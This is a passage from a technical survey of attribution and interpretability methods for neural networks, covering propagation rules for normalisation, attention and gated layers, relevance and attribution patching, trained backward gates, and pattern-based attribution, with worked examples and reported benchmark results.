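Normalisation causes a worse problem than doubling. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of its input vector and divides by the standard deviation, and RMSNorm divides by the root mean square. Multiplying the input by a constant therefore leaves the result unchanged, apart from the effect of a small stabilising term. By the scaling argument, the gradient-times-input scores at such a layer must add up to 0 whatever the output is.

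For the vector (3, 4), the root mean square is 3.54, and RMSNorm outputs (0.85, 1.13). For the first output, gradient times input gives the two entries scores of 0.54 and −0.54, which sum to 0. If the backward pass detaches the divisor, the scores are 0.85 and 0. These add up to the output, but they no longer show that a larger second entry lowers the first output by raising the divisor.

Edin and colleagues give a causal reason for omitting changes in the normalisation's scale from the gradient. Removing one component's output from the residual stream makes the vector smaller, so the normalisation amplifies everything that remains. The ordinary gradient includes this compensation and can make an important component look unimportant. Whether to omit it depends on the question, because the amplification does happen when someone removes the component.

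Nishankar and colleagues show that a missing normalisation rule can go unnoticed. They extended AttnLRP to five image transformers whose layers reduce the resolution step by step, and used plain gradients where no rule existed. The input relevance added up to 0 on four of them and to 3.08 times the class score on Swin-B. Yet the highest-scoring pixel still lay on the object in 80% to 98% of 100 images. Because a map can put its highest-scoring pixel on the object even when its relevance adds up to zero, conservation has to be checked directly.

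### The rules as detached computations

Every rule except the Taylor expansion can be implemented with one small change to the forward code. The changed code gives the same output as the original. Below, const(·) marks a detached quantity.

| Layer and rule | Ordinary computation | Computation with detaching |
|---|---|---|
| Product, half rule | a·b | ½·a·b + ½·const(a·b) |
| Product, content-only rule | a·b | const(a)·b |
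| SiLU, identity rule | z·s(z) | z·const(s(z)) |
| GELU, identity rule | z·Φ(z) | z·const(Φ(z)) |
| LayerNorm | (x − mean) / √(variance + ε) | (x − mean) / const(√(variance + ε)) |
| Attention, detached weights | Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ | Σⱼ const(Aᵢⱼ)vⱼ |

In the first row, only half of the product carries a gradient. For a = 0.5 and b = 4, the derivatives fall from 4 and 0.5 to 2 and 0.25, and multiplying each by its own factor gives 1 in both cases. AttnLRP's softmax step needs no change because it is the ordinary derivative multiplied by the score. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) applies this gradient form of AttnLRP to forecasting models and ranks the input variables by averaging the absolute scores over many inputs.

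Someone still has to apply the right rule to every layer of every new architecture. HiLRP reduces this work by sorting operations into four types:

- linear maps, which use the usual LRP rules for weighted sums
- products of two activations, where it detaches one factor
- normalisations and gates, where it detaches the divisor or the gate
- rearrangements of tokens, which need no rule

If each step conserves relevance, so does any sequence of steps. The recurrence in a state-space model falls outside the four types and needs its own rule. HiLRP also stops the run if any normalisation layer has not had its rule applied.

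The conservation guarantee is weaker at the pixels than the proof suggests. Nishankar and colleagues verified conservation to machine precision for the individual operations, but on the five pretrained networks the pixel scores added up to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score. They attribute the gap to the gamma rule in the convolutional layers and the patch embedding. In a separate test, they compared attributions for image segments with sampled Shapley values. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation was 0.417 for HiLRP and 0.321 for SmoothGrad, the best gradient method in that test.

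*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that the automatic-differentiation library records, rather than to layers. Its rules are defined for operations such as addition and multiplication, whatever layer they come from.

### Attribution patching with propagation rules

The same detached computations can score a language model's internal components. Activation patching runs a model on an original prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records the change in the output. It needs a separate run for every component. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed as a fast substitute, estimates all the changes at once by

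(activation on the second prompt − activation on the original) · gradient.

This formula requires only two forward passes and one backward pass. The estimate assumes that the gradient still holds after a large change in the activation, but this is often false for smooth activation functions. For example, the slope of SiLU at z = −2 is −0.09. Replacing −2 with 2 raises the output by 2, but the gradient-based estimate is a drop of 0.36.

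Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with LRP's signal. In the SiLU example, the identity rule uses the factor 0.12 and predicts a rise of 0.48, which has the right sign but is still too small. In the opposite direction, from 2 to −2, the true change is −2, while the gradient predicts −4.36 and the identity rule predicts −3.52. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be accurate because the rule's factor is the average slope between 0 and z, not between the two activations.

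Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on indirect object identification, using eight models and 100 pairs of prompts. A prompt such as "Then, Anna and Ben went to the shop. Anna gave a book to" should continue with "Ben". The second prompt in each pair swaps the subject and the indirect object. They took the difference between the two names' logits (the scores before the softmax) as the output. The table gives each method's correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. MLP is another name for a feed-forward layer.

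| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.753 → 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 → 0.993 | 0.961 → 0.982 | 0.671 → 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.740 → 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 → 0.967 | 0.981 → 0.986 | 0.728 → 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 → 0.948 | 0.879 → 0.903 | 0.695 → 0.874 |
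| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 → 0.981 | 0.933 → 0.965 | 0.684 → 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 → 0.622 | 0.395 → 0.569 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.391 → 0.769 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both correlations were above 0.96. The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model, so high correlations on small models may not hold for large ones.

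GPT-2 has no multiplicative gates in its feed-forward layers, so the rise from 0.006 to 0.956 for MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large is not evidence about the half rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the half rule only for Qwen2 and Gemma2, and used no special attention rule for any model. The gains on GPT-2 and Pythia therefore come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions. The experiment did not isolate the half rule's effect in the other three models, and it covered only one task, with sentences from three templates.

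Another experiment compared methods for finding the circuits (sets of connected components behind a behaviour) that make verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M. The components were features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express activations as a small number of active features. RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from Integrated Gradients with ten steps.

### Attention that compensates for a change

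RelP leaves the ordinary gradient in place at the softmax, where it can fail for a different reason. Edin and colleagues describe a head with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0) and values (1, 1, 0). Removing either of the first two scores changes nothing, because the softmax moves its weight to the other token, which has the same value. Removing both changes the output. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair and prove that it makes the gradient at the scores small. The signal at a score equals

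sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

which is another way to write the earlier softmax formula. It nearly vanishes when all tokens with large weights have similar effects g.

Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) recomputes the softmax at a temperature of 2 in the backward pass, which makes the weights more even. With scores of 5, 5 and 0, the weights at a temperature of 1 are 0.498, 0.498 and 0.003. The product of the first and third weights, s₁s₃, sets the size of the signal at the first score. It is 0.0017 at a temperature of 1 and 0.019 at a temperature of 2. GIM also detaches the divisor in normalisation layers and halves the gradient at three products: attention weights with values, queries with keys, and gates with content in the feed-forward layer.

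In tests on language models, Edin and colleagues found self-repair in every input, averaging between 65 and 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each alone. The modified gradient approximated the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did.

GIM also did well at locating circuits on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Its average score for how well the selected connections reproduce a behaviour was 2.13, compared with 1.56 for attribution patching with Integrated Gradients and 0.93 with the plain gradient. GIM had no clear advantage over Integrated Gradients on a second score, which ignores the signs of the attributions, so its lead on the first may come from separating helpful connections from harmful ones.

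Edin and colleagues tested GIM by removing one part at a time and found that the half rule accounted for much of its performance. They scored each version by how far the prediction fell after they removed the highest-ranked tokens, so a higher score is better. On Gemma-2 2B and the question-answering dataset BoolQ, the full method scored 0.59, compared with 0.09 without the half rule, 0.37 without the normalisation rule and 0.53 without the softmax temperature. The order varied on other models. Leaving out the normalisation rule lowered the score most on LLaMA-3.2 1B, but raised it from 0.61 to 0.67 on Qwen-2.5 3B. AttnLRP, which also uses halving, came close to GIM in most comparisons and was better in several.

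Edin and colleagues call the division by 2 an oversimplification. It is exact when the component under study supplies both factors, but a component may write only to the queries while another supplies the keys. In the example with a product of 180, removing such a component would still lower the output by 180, but the half rule would attribute only 90 to it. The raised temperature has a similar limit, because it assumes that a change reaches all the competing attention scores together.

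### Weighting the gate and content paths

In *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (LTP), Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) make the split between gate and content an adjustable setting. A language model computes a word's logit as the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for that word. LTP takes this fixed vector as a target direction and carries it backward. At each layer, it adds what returns through the feed-forward neurons and then through the attention heads. The score of a token's embedding or a component's output is its dot product with the target at that point, and computing it does not require a second prompt.

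For a SwiGLU neuron with output SiLU(s) × v, let λ be the dot product of the neuron's output weights with the incoming target. The two paths then carry these signals:

- content path, to v: SiLU(s) · λ
- gate path, to s: (SiLU(s)/s) · v · λ

In a gated layer, LTP multiplies the signals passed back to s and v by weights that add up to 1. For s = 2, v = 3 and λ = 1, the signals before weighting are 2.64 for s and 1.76 for v. Multiplying either signal by its own input gives the whole output, 5.28, so the weighted attributions add up to the output for any weights that sum to 1. Attention has three paths, through the queries, keys and values, and LTP uses AttnLRP's expansion at the softmax.

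By default, LTP gives half of the weight to content everywhere. In attention, values get 0.5 and queries and keys get 0.25 each, the same split the half rule produces when applied first to attention weights and values and then to queries and keys. When content gets all the weight, LTP becomes the content-only rule with detached attention.

Jantsch and colleagues tested token scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They recorded the probability of the correct answer after setting the embeddings of the highest-ranked tokens to zero, and again after keeping only those tokens. The total below is the result for keeping them minus the result for zeroing them, so higher is better.

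| Method | Facts (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated Gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Mean attention weight | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The advantage was largest on film reviews, where many words carry the sentiment. On reading comprehension, averaging the attention weights did almost as well. The comparison included neither AttnLRP nor GIM, the methods whose rules are closest to LTP's.

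For attention heads and neurons, LTP's total on facts was 123.5, against 81.4 for attribution patching. Totals can exceed 100 because a few selected components can give the correct word a higher probability than the full model does if the components that oppose it are absent. On indirect object identification, the totals were 86.9 for LTP, 84.4 for attribution patching and 92.9 for ranking attention heads by the size of their activations. Jantsch and colleagues nevertheless describe LTP as the best method on both tasks. They point out that it finds the key components earlier, and that its score later falls as opposing components return.

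Jantsch and colleagues varied the share of weight on content in a sensitivity study on the facts dataset. Token scores were best at 50% to 70%, while component scores were best at about 20%, possibly because the input tokens supply most of the information, whereas many heads and neurons matter because they control where information goes. A rule that suits heatmaps over a prompt may therefore be a poor choice for finding circuits. Jantsch and colleagues use 50% for both, which is a compromise between the two optima and does not follow from the theory.

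LTP also loses much of the output across the layers. Jantsch and colleagues report that the constant terms from the softmax absorb about 2.3% per layer. They measure a normalised gap of 0.73 between the input scores and the target logit, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. If each of the model's 32 layers lost 2.3% of the logit, the total loss would be 74%, which is consistent with the gap of 0.73.

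A direct comparison of LTP with activation patching covered all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 200 examples of indirect object identification. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80 and shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Among the heads with a clear causal effect, the signs always agreed and the rank correlation was 0.905. Over all heads, the rank correlation was only 0.39, because about 900 of them had almost no effect and small errors were enough to change their order. LTP can identify the few heads that matter for this task, but its ranking of the rest carries little information.

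## Backward gates trained separately for each input

In LTP, the share of weight on content is set by hand. Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020) instead trained the gates in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*. They argue that no fixed formula suits every network and image, since a rule that works on a clean background may fail on a cluttered one. Their method fits a new set of gates for each image and target class and keeps the classifier's weights fixed.

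### The training loop

One round of training has six steps:

1. Run the image x through the classifier and record the score F(x) of the target class.
2. Send a signal of 1 back from the target class and 0 from the other classes. At each nonlinear layer, a trainable module takes the place of the usual ReLU gate.
3. Multiply the signal that reaches the input by the image to get an attribution map A.
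4. Rescale A to lie between 0 and 1, and turn it into two masks.
5. Run the classifier on the image under each mask.
6. Compute a loss from the two results and update the modules.

With s for the sigmoid function, the masks are

M⁺ = 1 − s(γ(A − α)) and M⁻ = s(γ(A − β)).

Yang and colleagues set α to 0.75, β to 0.25 and γ to 10, so the masks take these values:

| Rescaled score | M⁺ | M⁻ |
|---|---|---|
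| 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

M⁺ dims the pixels with the highest scores, and M⁻ dims those with the lowest. The loss has three parts:

- L⁺ = F(x·M⁺) − F(x)
- L⁻ = F(x) − F(x·M⁻)
- Lₘ = ‖1 − M⁺‖₁ + ‖1 − M⁻‖₁

The total loss is L⁺ + L⁻ + λLₘ, with λ = 0.1. Yang and colleagues call the first two terms the sign-aware loss. L⁺ falls when dimming the top pixels lowers the class score, and L⁻ falls when dimming the bottom pixels raises it. The original score F(x) cancels in the sum, so training widens the gap between the two masked scores. The mask penalty Lₘ measures the total dimming. The paper describes F as the score before the softmax in one passage and as the predicted probability in another.

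The update in step 6 needs second-order gradients because the loss depends on the map, which a backward pass produces. The software must record that backward pass as an ordinary computation and differentiate through it. In the three-unit network, if m₂ is the gate of unit 2, that unit sends −2m₂ to x₁. The derivative of this signal with respect to m₂ is −2, which the optimiser uses to determine how changing the gate will affect the score of x₁.

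### What the module receives

In the paper's formula, the module G takes only the incoming signal u, and G(u) is the signal below the layer. The implementation section describes G as multiplying its parameters θ elementwise by "the input feature map" and then applying tanh. If the feature map is the incoming signal, the module computes tanh(θu). If it is the layer's activations a, the module is most naturally read as a gate tanh(θa) that multiplies u.

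The two readings lead to different explanations. With θ = 1, the first turns the incoming signals 1, −2 and 1 of the three-unit network into 0.76, −0.96 and 0.76. Unit 2's signal was twice the size of unit 1's and is now only 1.27 times its size, and unit 3 passes a signal although it is inactive. Under the second reading, where a is the ReLU's output, unit 3 passes no signal because tanh(0) = 0.

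The text supports both readings. Yang and colleagues explain one design's failure by its effect on "the gradients", which fits the first. But they also run an all-zero image through the network and subtract its activations from those of the real image, as DeepLIFT does, to give the module extra cues. This step has no obvious purpose unless the module uses activations. The code would show which reading is correct, but *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* reports that none was public, and the conference page for Yang and colleagues' paper links only to a PDF.

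### One gate per channel or per position

Yang and colleagues describe two versions of the module. One has a parameter for each channel, shared across all positions in the image. The other has a parameter for each channel at each position. For the 13 convolutional ReLU layers of VGG-16, the first version has 4,224 parameters and the second about 13.5 million. The input image has 150,528 values, so the second version fits 90 parameters for every score in the map. (The paper places modules only between convolutions, which may exclude the last of these layers, but this hardly changes the totals.)

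Per-channel gates can produce only a small fraction of all possible maps, because 4,224 numbers can't set 150,528 scores independently. Each gate also has the same value on the object and in the background. Per-position gates have neither limit. After VGG-16's first convolution, there are 64 gates at each position and only three map values to set. Small gate values are enough because the map is rescaled afterwards. If gates can also be negative, as tanh allows, this layer alone could in principle produce almost any map.

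Yang and colleagues used gates per position for their main experiments. They report that the shared version also improved results considerably despite its simplicity.

### The freedom of three gates

The three-unit network shows what this freedom means for a single explanation. Let the gates be m₁, m₂ and m₃. At x = (2, 1), the signal at the inputs is

(m₁ − t, m₁ + t), where t = 2m₂ + m₃.

With gates between 0 and 1, the first entry can lie anywhere from −3 to 1, so x₁ can count for or against the output. Several rules from earlier sections are special cases. The last column gives Yang and colleagues' loss, assuming that rescaling maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1.

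| m₁, m₂, m₃ | Signal at (x₁, x₂) | Times input | Equivalent rule | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | Guided backpropagation | 3.96 |
| 1, 0.25, 0 | (0.5, 1.5) | (1, 1.5) | None | −3.59 |
| 1, 0, 1 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Deconvnet | −3.59 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | Same map as the deconvnet | −3.59 |
| 1, 1, 0 | (−1, 3) | (−2, 3) | Gradient | −3.59 |

The loss correctly penalizes the first row, which ranks x₁ above x₂ even though dimming x₂ lowers the output and dimming x₁ raises it. But the loss is the same for all the other rows, whether they give x₁ a positive, zero or negative score, because rescaling turns each of these maps into (0, 1) and loses the position of zero. On a photograph, the scores between the extremes also affect the loss, but rescaling still loses the position of zero, so the "sign-aware" loss compares high scores with low ones without determining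 their signs.

Two different gate settings produce the deconvnet's map. In one, unit 2 is shut and unit 3 is open, and in the other, unit 2 is half open and unit 3 is shut. Fitted gates therefore may not show which units mattered, even when the map is good.

Yang and colleagues do not require conservation, which would remove some of this freedom. In the three-unit network, conservation would mean 3m₁ − t = 1, which still allows x₁ any score from −2 (the gradient times input result) to 2/3 (the z-plus result).

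### What restrains the gates

The mask penalty constrains masks only weakly. Yang and colleagues introduce it to rule out masks that are all zeros or all ones, but it is smallest when a mask is all ones. If rescaling always produces a 0 and a 1, neither kind of mask can occur even without the penalty. When they raised λ from 0.1 to 1 in their sensitivity tests, the deletion score (lower is better) stayed between 0.21 and 0.23.

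The form of the module matters more. When Yang and colleagues used a standard convolution as the module, they got no meaningful map. They attribute this to the convolution changing the gradients so much that the result no longer relates to the model. A gate only scales the signal at one unit before it passes down through that unit's own weights, whereas a convolution can also move the signal to other channels, where it passes through unrelated weights. The number of parameters is a less likely cause, since a 3×3 convolution at each of the 13 layers would add about 16 million weights, not many more than the gates per position.

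Running the classifier on masked images is the main check on the map, because pixels get high scores only if dimming them lowers the class score. This ties the map to the model's behaviour on masked photographs, which look unlike the training images. The optimiser can therefore produce adversarial evidence. Wagner and colleagues use a filter against this, but Yang and colleagues have no equivalent, although they mention a Gaussian filter as an optional way to get smoother masks.

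Stopping training early may also help, because it keeps the gates closer to their starting values. The deletion score fell from 0.86 after one iteration to 0.29 after eight and 0.23 after sixty, so most of the improvement came within the first eight iterations. The map before training scored poorly.

### Deletion, retraining and ablation

Yang and colleagues first tested the maps by deleting up to 5% of the pixels and recording the change in the class score, averaged over 1,000 images. On handwritten digits, all methods did about equally well. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, their method caused the steepest drop in the class score on both networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on all three networks for ImageNet. When they deleted the lowest-scoring pixels first on ImageNet, only their method raised the class score.

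These results measure nearly the same thing that the loss optimises. L⁺ and L⁻ are deletion tests on the top and bottom pixels, respectively, both run on the same image and classifier. The comparison shows that training achieves its objective, but most of the competing methods were not optimised for that objective.

The retraining test, which Kim and colleagues also used for RectGrad, is more independent because it measures the accuracy of a newly trained network. Yang and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, deleting the highest-scoring pixels first, with a small network whose accuracy on intact images was 80.73% (lower accuracy after deletion is better):

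| Pixels deleted | Random choice | Squared SmoothGrad | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73.65% | 74.90% | 71.83% |
| 50% | 72.46% | 72.97% | 69.81% |
| 60% | 70.89% | 70.79% | 67.32% |
| 70% | 68.98% | 68.33% | 63.80% |
| 80% | 65.85% | 65.19% | 59.08% |
| 90% | 59.58% | 57.47% | 50.72% |

Squared SmoothGrad averages the squares of the gradients. It was worse than random deletion at 40% and 50% and only slightly better after that, so it is a weak baseline. The trained gates beat random deletion at every level, by 1.8 percentage points at 40% and 8.9 at 90%. This is the best evidence in the paper that the maps find informative pixels, but it comes from one small network and one dataset.

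In the ablation tests, replacing the sign-aware loss made the map much worse at finding pixels that count against the class but had little effect on the highest-scoring pixels. Leaving out the reference activations changed little, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the module is flexible enough without them.

They also show maps for misclassified images that don't match what a person would point to, yet masking the marked pixels sharply reduced the wrong prediction. In a composite picture of a rhinoceros beetle and a Land Rover, the map moved to whichever object they chose as the target. Both examples suggest that the maps depend to some extent on the model's behaviour, but a method that runs deletion tests during training should be expected to pass both.

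### Gates that split the output

Disentangled masked backpropagation (DMBP), the method in *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation*, restrains the gates by making them account for the output. It trains a gate σ between 0 and 1 for each channel at each position, and applies it on top of the ReLU gate, so inactive units stay shut. One backward pass multiplies the signals by σ, and a second multiplies them by 1 − σ. Each pass yields scores for the inputs and biases, whose totals are y⁺ for the first and y⁻ for the second. The rest of the output is

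y~ = y − y⁺ − y⁻,

which the paper calls the nuisance term. Training minimises

y⁻ − y⁺ + |y~|.

The method thus tries to make the positive and negative evidence as large as possible while keeping the remainder small. The final map is the sum of the signals from the two passes, multiplied by the input.

In the three-unit network, the best gates are 1 for unit 1 and 0 for unit 2. The first pass gives scores of (2, 1), which add up to 3, and the second gives (−4, 2), which add up to −2. Adding the two sets of scores gives (−2, 3), the same as gradient times input. With one hidden layer, the combined scores equal gradient times input whatever the gates are, since σ and 1 − σ add up to 1.

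The gates change the final map only when there are two or more hidden layers. A path with gates σ₁ and σ₂ keeps a share σ₁σ₂ in the first pass and (1 − σ₁)(1 − σ₂) in the second. The map loses the rest, which is the part of the path that is "positive" at one layer and "negative" at the other. If both gates are 0.5, the map loses half of the path. If all gates were 0.5 in a network with 13 gated layers, only 1/4,096 of each path would remain. This may be one reason random starting values sometimes worked badly. DMBP instead starts a gate at 0.88 where the signals in both passes are positive, at 0.12 where both are negative, and at 0.5 where they disagree.

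The penalty on y~ applies only to the total, so the dropped paths could contain large scores for individual pixels that cancel out without adding to the loss. If the total reaches zero, the remaining input and bias scores add up to the output, which Yang and colleagues' method does not guarantee.

The DMBP loss never runs the classifier on an altered image, so tests that alter the image are less circular than they were for Yang and colleagues. The main test starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and measures the area under the class probability curve (higher is better). The comparison includes Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer by their gradients and enlarges the result to the image's size.

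| Method | VOC, VGG-16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG-16 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Yang and colleagues, reimplemented | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| DMBP | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.56 |

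DMBP scored best in three of the four settings, and Grad-CAM scored best in the fourth, ImageNet with VGG-16. The reimplemented version of Yang and colleagues' method did better than gradient times input but worse than SmoothGrad in every setting, although the method had led in its original deletion tests. The unclear description of the module and the change of test could each explain part of the difference, so this result weakens the original claim but does not refute it.

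An ablation shows how much the split contributes. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, training the positive part alone scored 0.50, adding the negative part gave 0.51, and adding the nuisance penalty gave 0.57. On VOC with VGG-16, the positive part alone did best, at 0.62 against 0.57 for the full loss, but it was poor at finding negative evidence. In a test that restores the lowest-scoring pixels first and looks for other classes in the picture, it scored 0.06, compared with 0.16 for the full loss.

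No method from 2025 or 2026 appears to train the backward rule separately for each input. Recent methods that change the backward gates, such as those of Satkiewicz and colleagues and *Playing the Network Backward*, compute the gates by formula and leave only a few settings to choose. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* defines a general "filtering rule" that inserts a filter at each layer of the backward pass. Trained gates would fit this definition, but the paper applies it to hand-designed rules. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) does optimise for a single image, but it fits a network that produces a mask of a chosen area over the image and does not change the propagation rule.

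### Control gates in the forward pass

Gates in the forward pass change what the network computes, so one can check directly whether the gated network still gives the same answer. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached a control gate to every channel of a trained classifier. Each gate multiplies its channel's output at all positions. For one image, they minimise

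L(f(x), f(x; Λ)) + γ Σ|λ|,

where Λ is the full set of gates λ, f(x) is the original network's list of class probabilities, and L is the cross-entropy between that list and the gated network's. The second term pushes gates toward zero. The gates cannot be negative, since that would reverse a channel's activations, but they may exceed 1 to make up for channels that have been shut.

All gates start at 1, and training runs for 30 steps. Wang and colleagues keep the gates with the lowest loss among those that leave the top prediction unchanged. If no step meets this condition, they reset every gate to 1. The target is the network's own prediction, so the method also applies to images the network misclassifies.

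On VGG-16, an average of 13.5% of the channels stayed open. The gated network had the same top-1 accuracy as the full network by construction, and its top-5 accuracy was 88.54%, compared with 89.99% for the full network. Two simpler methods that removed channels with small weights or small activations had to keep about 89% of all channels. In the full network, Wang and colleagues then shut the 1% of open channels with the largest gates, or 0.13% of all channels, which reduced top-1 accuracy by 33.84%.

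This last test shows that the selected channels matter to the full network, but not that the gated network reaches its answer in the same way. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, point out that shutting off one unit can activate another that was inactive on the original input. For example, a network could have two units, A = ReLU(x) and B = ReLU(3 − 2A), and output A + B. At x = 3, A is 3, B is 0 and the output is 3. If a gate shuts off A, B rises to 3 and the output is still 3. Keeping only A and keeping only B therefore give the same output with the same number of open gates, so the objective scores them equally, even though only A was active before gating.

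Khakzar and colleagues measured how often this happens in VGG-16 on 1,000 ImageNet images, using a gate for each neuron rather than each channel. They checked how many of the top 10% of selected neurons had originally been inactive. The share was about 69% when they deliberately searched for misleading solutions while still trying to preserve the response, and about 8% when they used the objective of Wang and colleagues with gates that started at 1. With the same objective but random starting values between 0 and 1, the selection moved further from the originally active neurons, so starting the gates at 1 helps keep the explanation close to the real computation.

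To fix this, they select neurons by a contribution score such as activation times gradient, which is always 0 for an inactive neuron. This replaces the trained gates with hard gates set by a formula. DMBP avoids the same problem in the backward pass by keeping the ReLU gates. In Yang and colleagues' method, whether an inactive unit can pass a signal depends on which reading of the module is correct.

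### Noise instead of zeros

A gate that shuts a channel feeds zeros to the next layer, which may be unusual values there. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, use noise with realistic statistics instead. They choose one layer with activations R and replace them with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and variance as each activation has over the data. A gate of 1 passes the activation unchanged, and a gate of 0 replaces it entirely with noise. The method is called an information bottleneck because the noise limits how much the later layers can learn about R.

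The gates minimise the classifier's cross-entropy loss for the target class plus β times the information that passes through. For one activation that lies d standard deviations from its mean, that information is

−log(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²d² − 1].

Dividing by log 2 converts it to bits. With λ = 0.5, an activation at its mean passes 0.46 bits, and one that is two standard deviations away passes 1.18 bits. The attribution map is the sum of these bits over the channels at each position. Sarpong and Commey describe the noise scale as the attribution, but the two activations in this example have the same gate and different scores.

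Schulz and colleagues start with λ at about 0.993 and take ten optimisation steps, each with ten different noise samples. Unless the gates are constrained further, they overfit to a grid pattern, because layers that skip positions ignore parts of their input. Blurring the gates during training prevents this, whereas blurring the finished map would come after the optimiser had already fitted the grid.

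The formula gives an upper bound on the information because it assumes that activations vary independently, and overlap between them can only make the true amount smaller. If a region has a score of zero, the classifier therefore doesn't need information from it to make the prediction, though Schulz and colleagues note that the network may still use that information when no noise is present. Backward gates can't guarantee that a region is unneeded, because closing one doesn't change the classifier's computation.

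The gated network can also behave differently from the original. After optimisation, it usually assigns the target class a probability close to 1. Schulz and colleagues take this as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against the class. Wang and colleagues' loss would penalise such a change, because it compares all the class probabilities with those of the original network.

One test took as many top-scoring pixels as the object's bounding box contains and measured the share that fell inside the box. On ResNet-50, the method reached 62.0%, and the best competing method, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, reached 46.8%. The two were almost equal on a deletion benchmark that combines the results of removing the highest-scoring tiles first and the lowest-scoring tiles first. The method scored 0.572 against 0.565 with small tiles, and 0.571 against 0.577 with larger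 ones. Schulz and colleagues chose their settings on the deletion benchmark, so the bounding-box result is less affected by tuning, but it measures whether high scores fall on the object, not whether the network used those pixels. The method can also miss evidence the network used. When a picture contains several objects of the same class, one may be enough for the prediction, and the noise can then hide the others.

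## Gates and rules fitted on a dataset

Fitting gates to a single image takes a new optimisation run for every explanation, and the gates are tested on the same image they were fitted to. Fitting a rule once on many inputs avoids both problems, because later explanations need no further training and the rule can be tested on held-out inputs. Methods fit anything from a single constant to a backward weight for every connection in the network.

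### Weights that cancel a distractor

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, argue for estimating the backward weights from data, and they begin with a linear model. Its two inputs follow

x = y·(1, 0) + ε·(1, 1),

where y is the quantity to predict and ε is random. They call the first term the signal and the second the distractor. A linear model w·x returns y for every ε only if w·(1, 0) = 1 and w·(1, 1) = 0, which gives w = (1, −1). The second input equals ε and contains no information about y. It has a large weight only because the model needs it to subtract the distractor from the first input.

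For y = 0.5 and ε = 2, the input is (2.5, 2), and gradient times input gives scores of 2.5 and −2. The distractor contributes 2 of the 2.5 and all of the −2. If the distractor pointed along (1, 2) instead, the weights would become (1, −0.5), even though the signal's direction had not changed. The weights alone therefore do not determine the direction of the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues call that direction the pattern, a. They estimate it by requiring that what remains of the input after subtracting the signal is uncorrelated with the output:

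cov[x − a·y, y] = 0, so a = cov[x, y] / var[y].

In the example, this gives a = (1, 0). The estimate needs no labels, because y is the unit's own output. The signal in the input is then a·y = (0.5, 0), and multiplying it by the weights gives attributions of 0.5 and 0.

Whether these scores are better depends on what we want to know. Setting x₂ to zero would change the output from 0.5 to 2.5, so the model does use x₂, and a score of 0 doesn't reflect this. The pattern shows where the detected quantity appears in the data, while the gradient shows how the model extracts it. Kindermans and colleagues accept that the two complement each other, but they also call the pattern-based attribution the correct one for a linear model, which assumes that an input should get no credit for cancelling a distractor.

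### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative pre-activation, so its weights have to cancel the distractor only on inputs that activate it. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate a separate pattern for those inputs. With z for the pre-activation, E₊ for an average over the activating inputs and E for an average over all inputs, it is

a₊ = (E₊[x·z] − E₊[x]·E[z]) / (w·E₊[x·z] − w·E₊[x]·E[z]).

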